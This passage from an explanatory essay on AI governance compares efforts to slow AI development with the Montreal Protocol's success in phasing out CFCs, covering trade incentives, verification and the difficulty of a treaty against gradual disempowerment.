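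Amodei hopes to influence other companies by example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This could well spread practices that attract staff, but customers have little reason to prefer a company whose models arrive later. Fortune (2026) describes the leading companies as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave. It also reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, asked the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. This is close to what Young recommends, since these employees are asking for a collective way to change a process that they contribute to but can't change individually.

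None of this was mainly about gradual disempowerment, which safer models could even speed up.

### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

The Montreal Protocol owed some of its success to favourable conditions, such as the small number of CFC producers, but its negotiators also changed the incentives by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Outsiders lost another market each time a country joined, so joining became more attractive. Each of the 100 firms, by contrast, lost 4.9 by holding back, however many others did the same.

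The treaty also made it easier for poorer countries to join. They had ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them. The first target was only to halve the production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments tightened it as the science improved and companies found substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Scientists could detect violations of the CFC ban by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

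A treaty to slow AI training could copy some of these methods. According to an analysis from Fudan University, leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time, with effective verification, and both the United States and China would need to take part. Inspectors could look for the big data centres full of specialized chips that large training runs use. Countries that signed could also refuse to sell chips to those that didn't.

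A treaty against gradual disempowerment itself would be much harder to write than the one that phased out ozone-depleting refrigerants. Those gases can be measured in air samples, but there is no comparable way to measure how much judgement ministries have handed over to AI. Unlike switching refrigerants, keeping human officials also means giving up some of what AI could do. Governments are more likely to agree on a few specific limits that they want for their own reasons. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to verify compliance.

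Such statements are weak, but the ozone negotiations also started with a weak agreement. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not commit to cutting CFCs. They agreed on the first cuts two years later.
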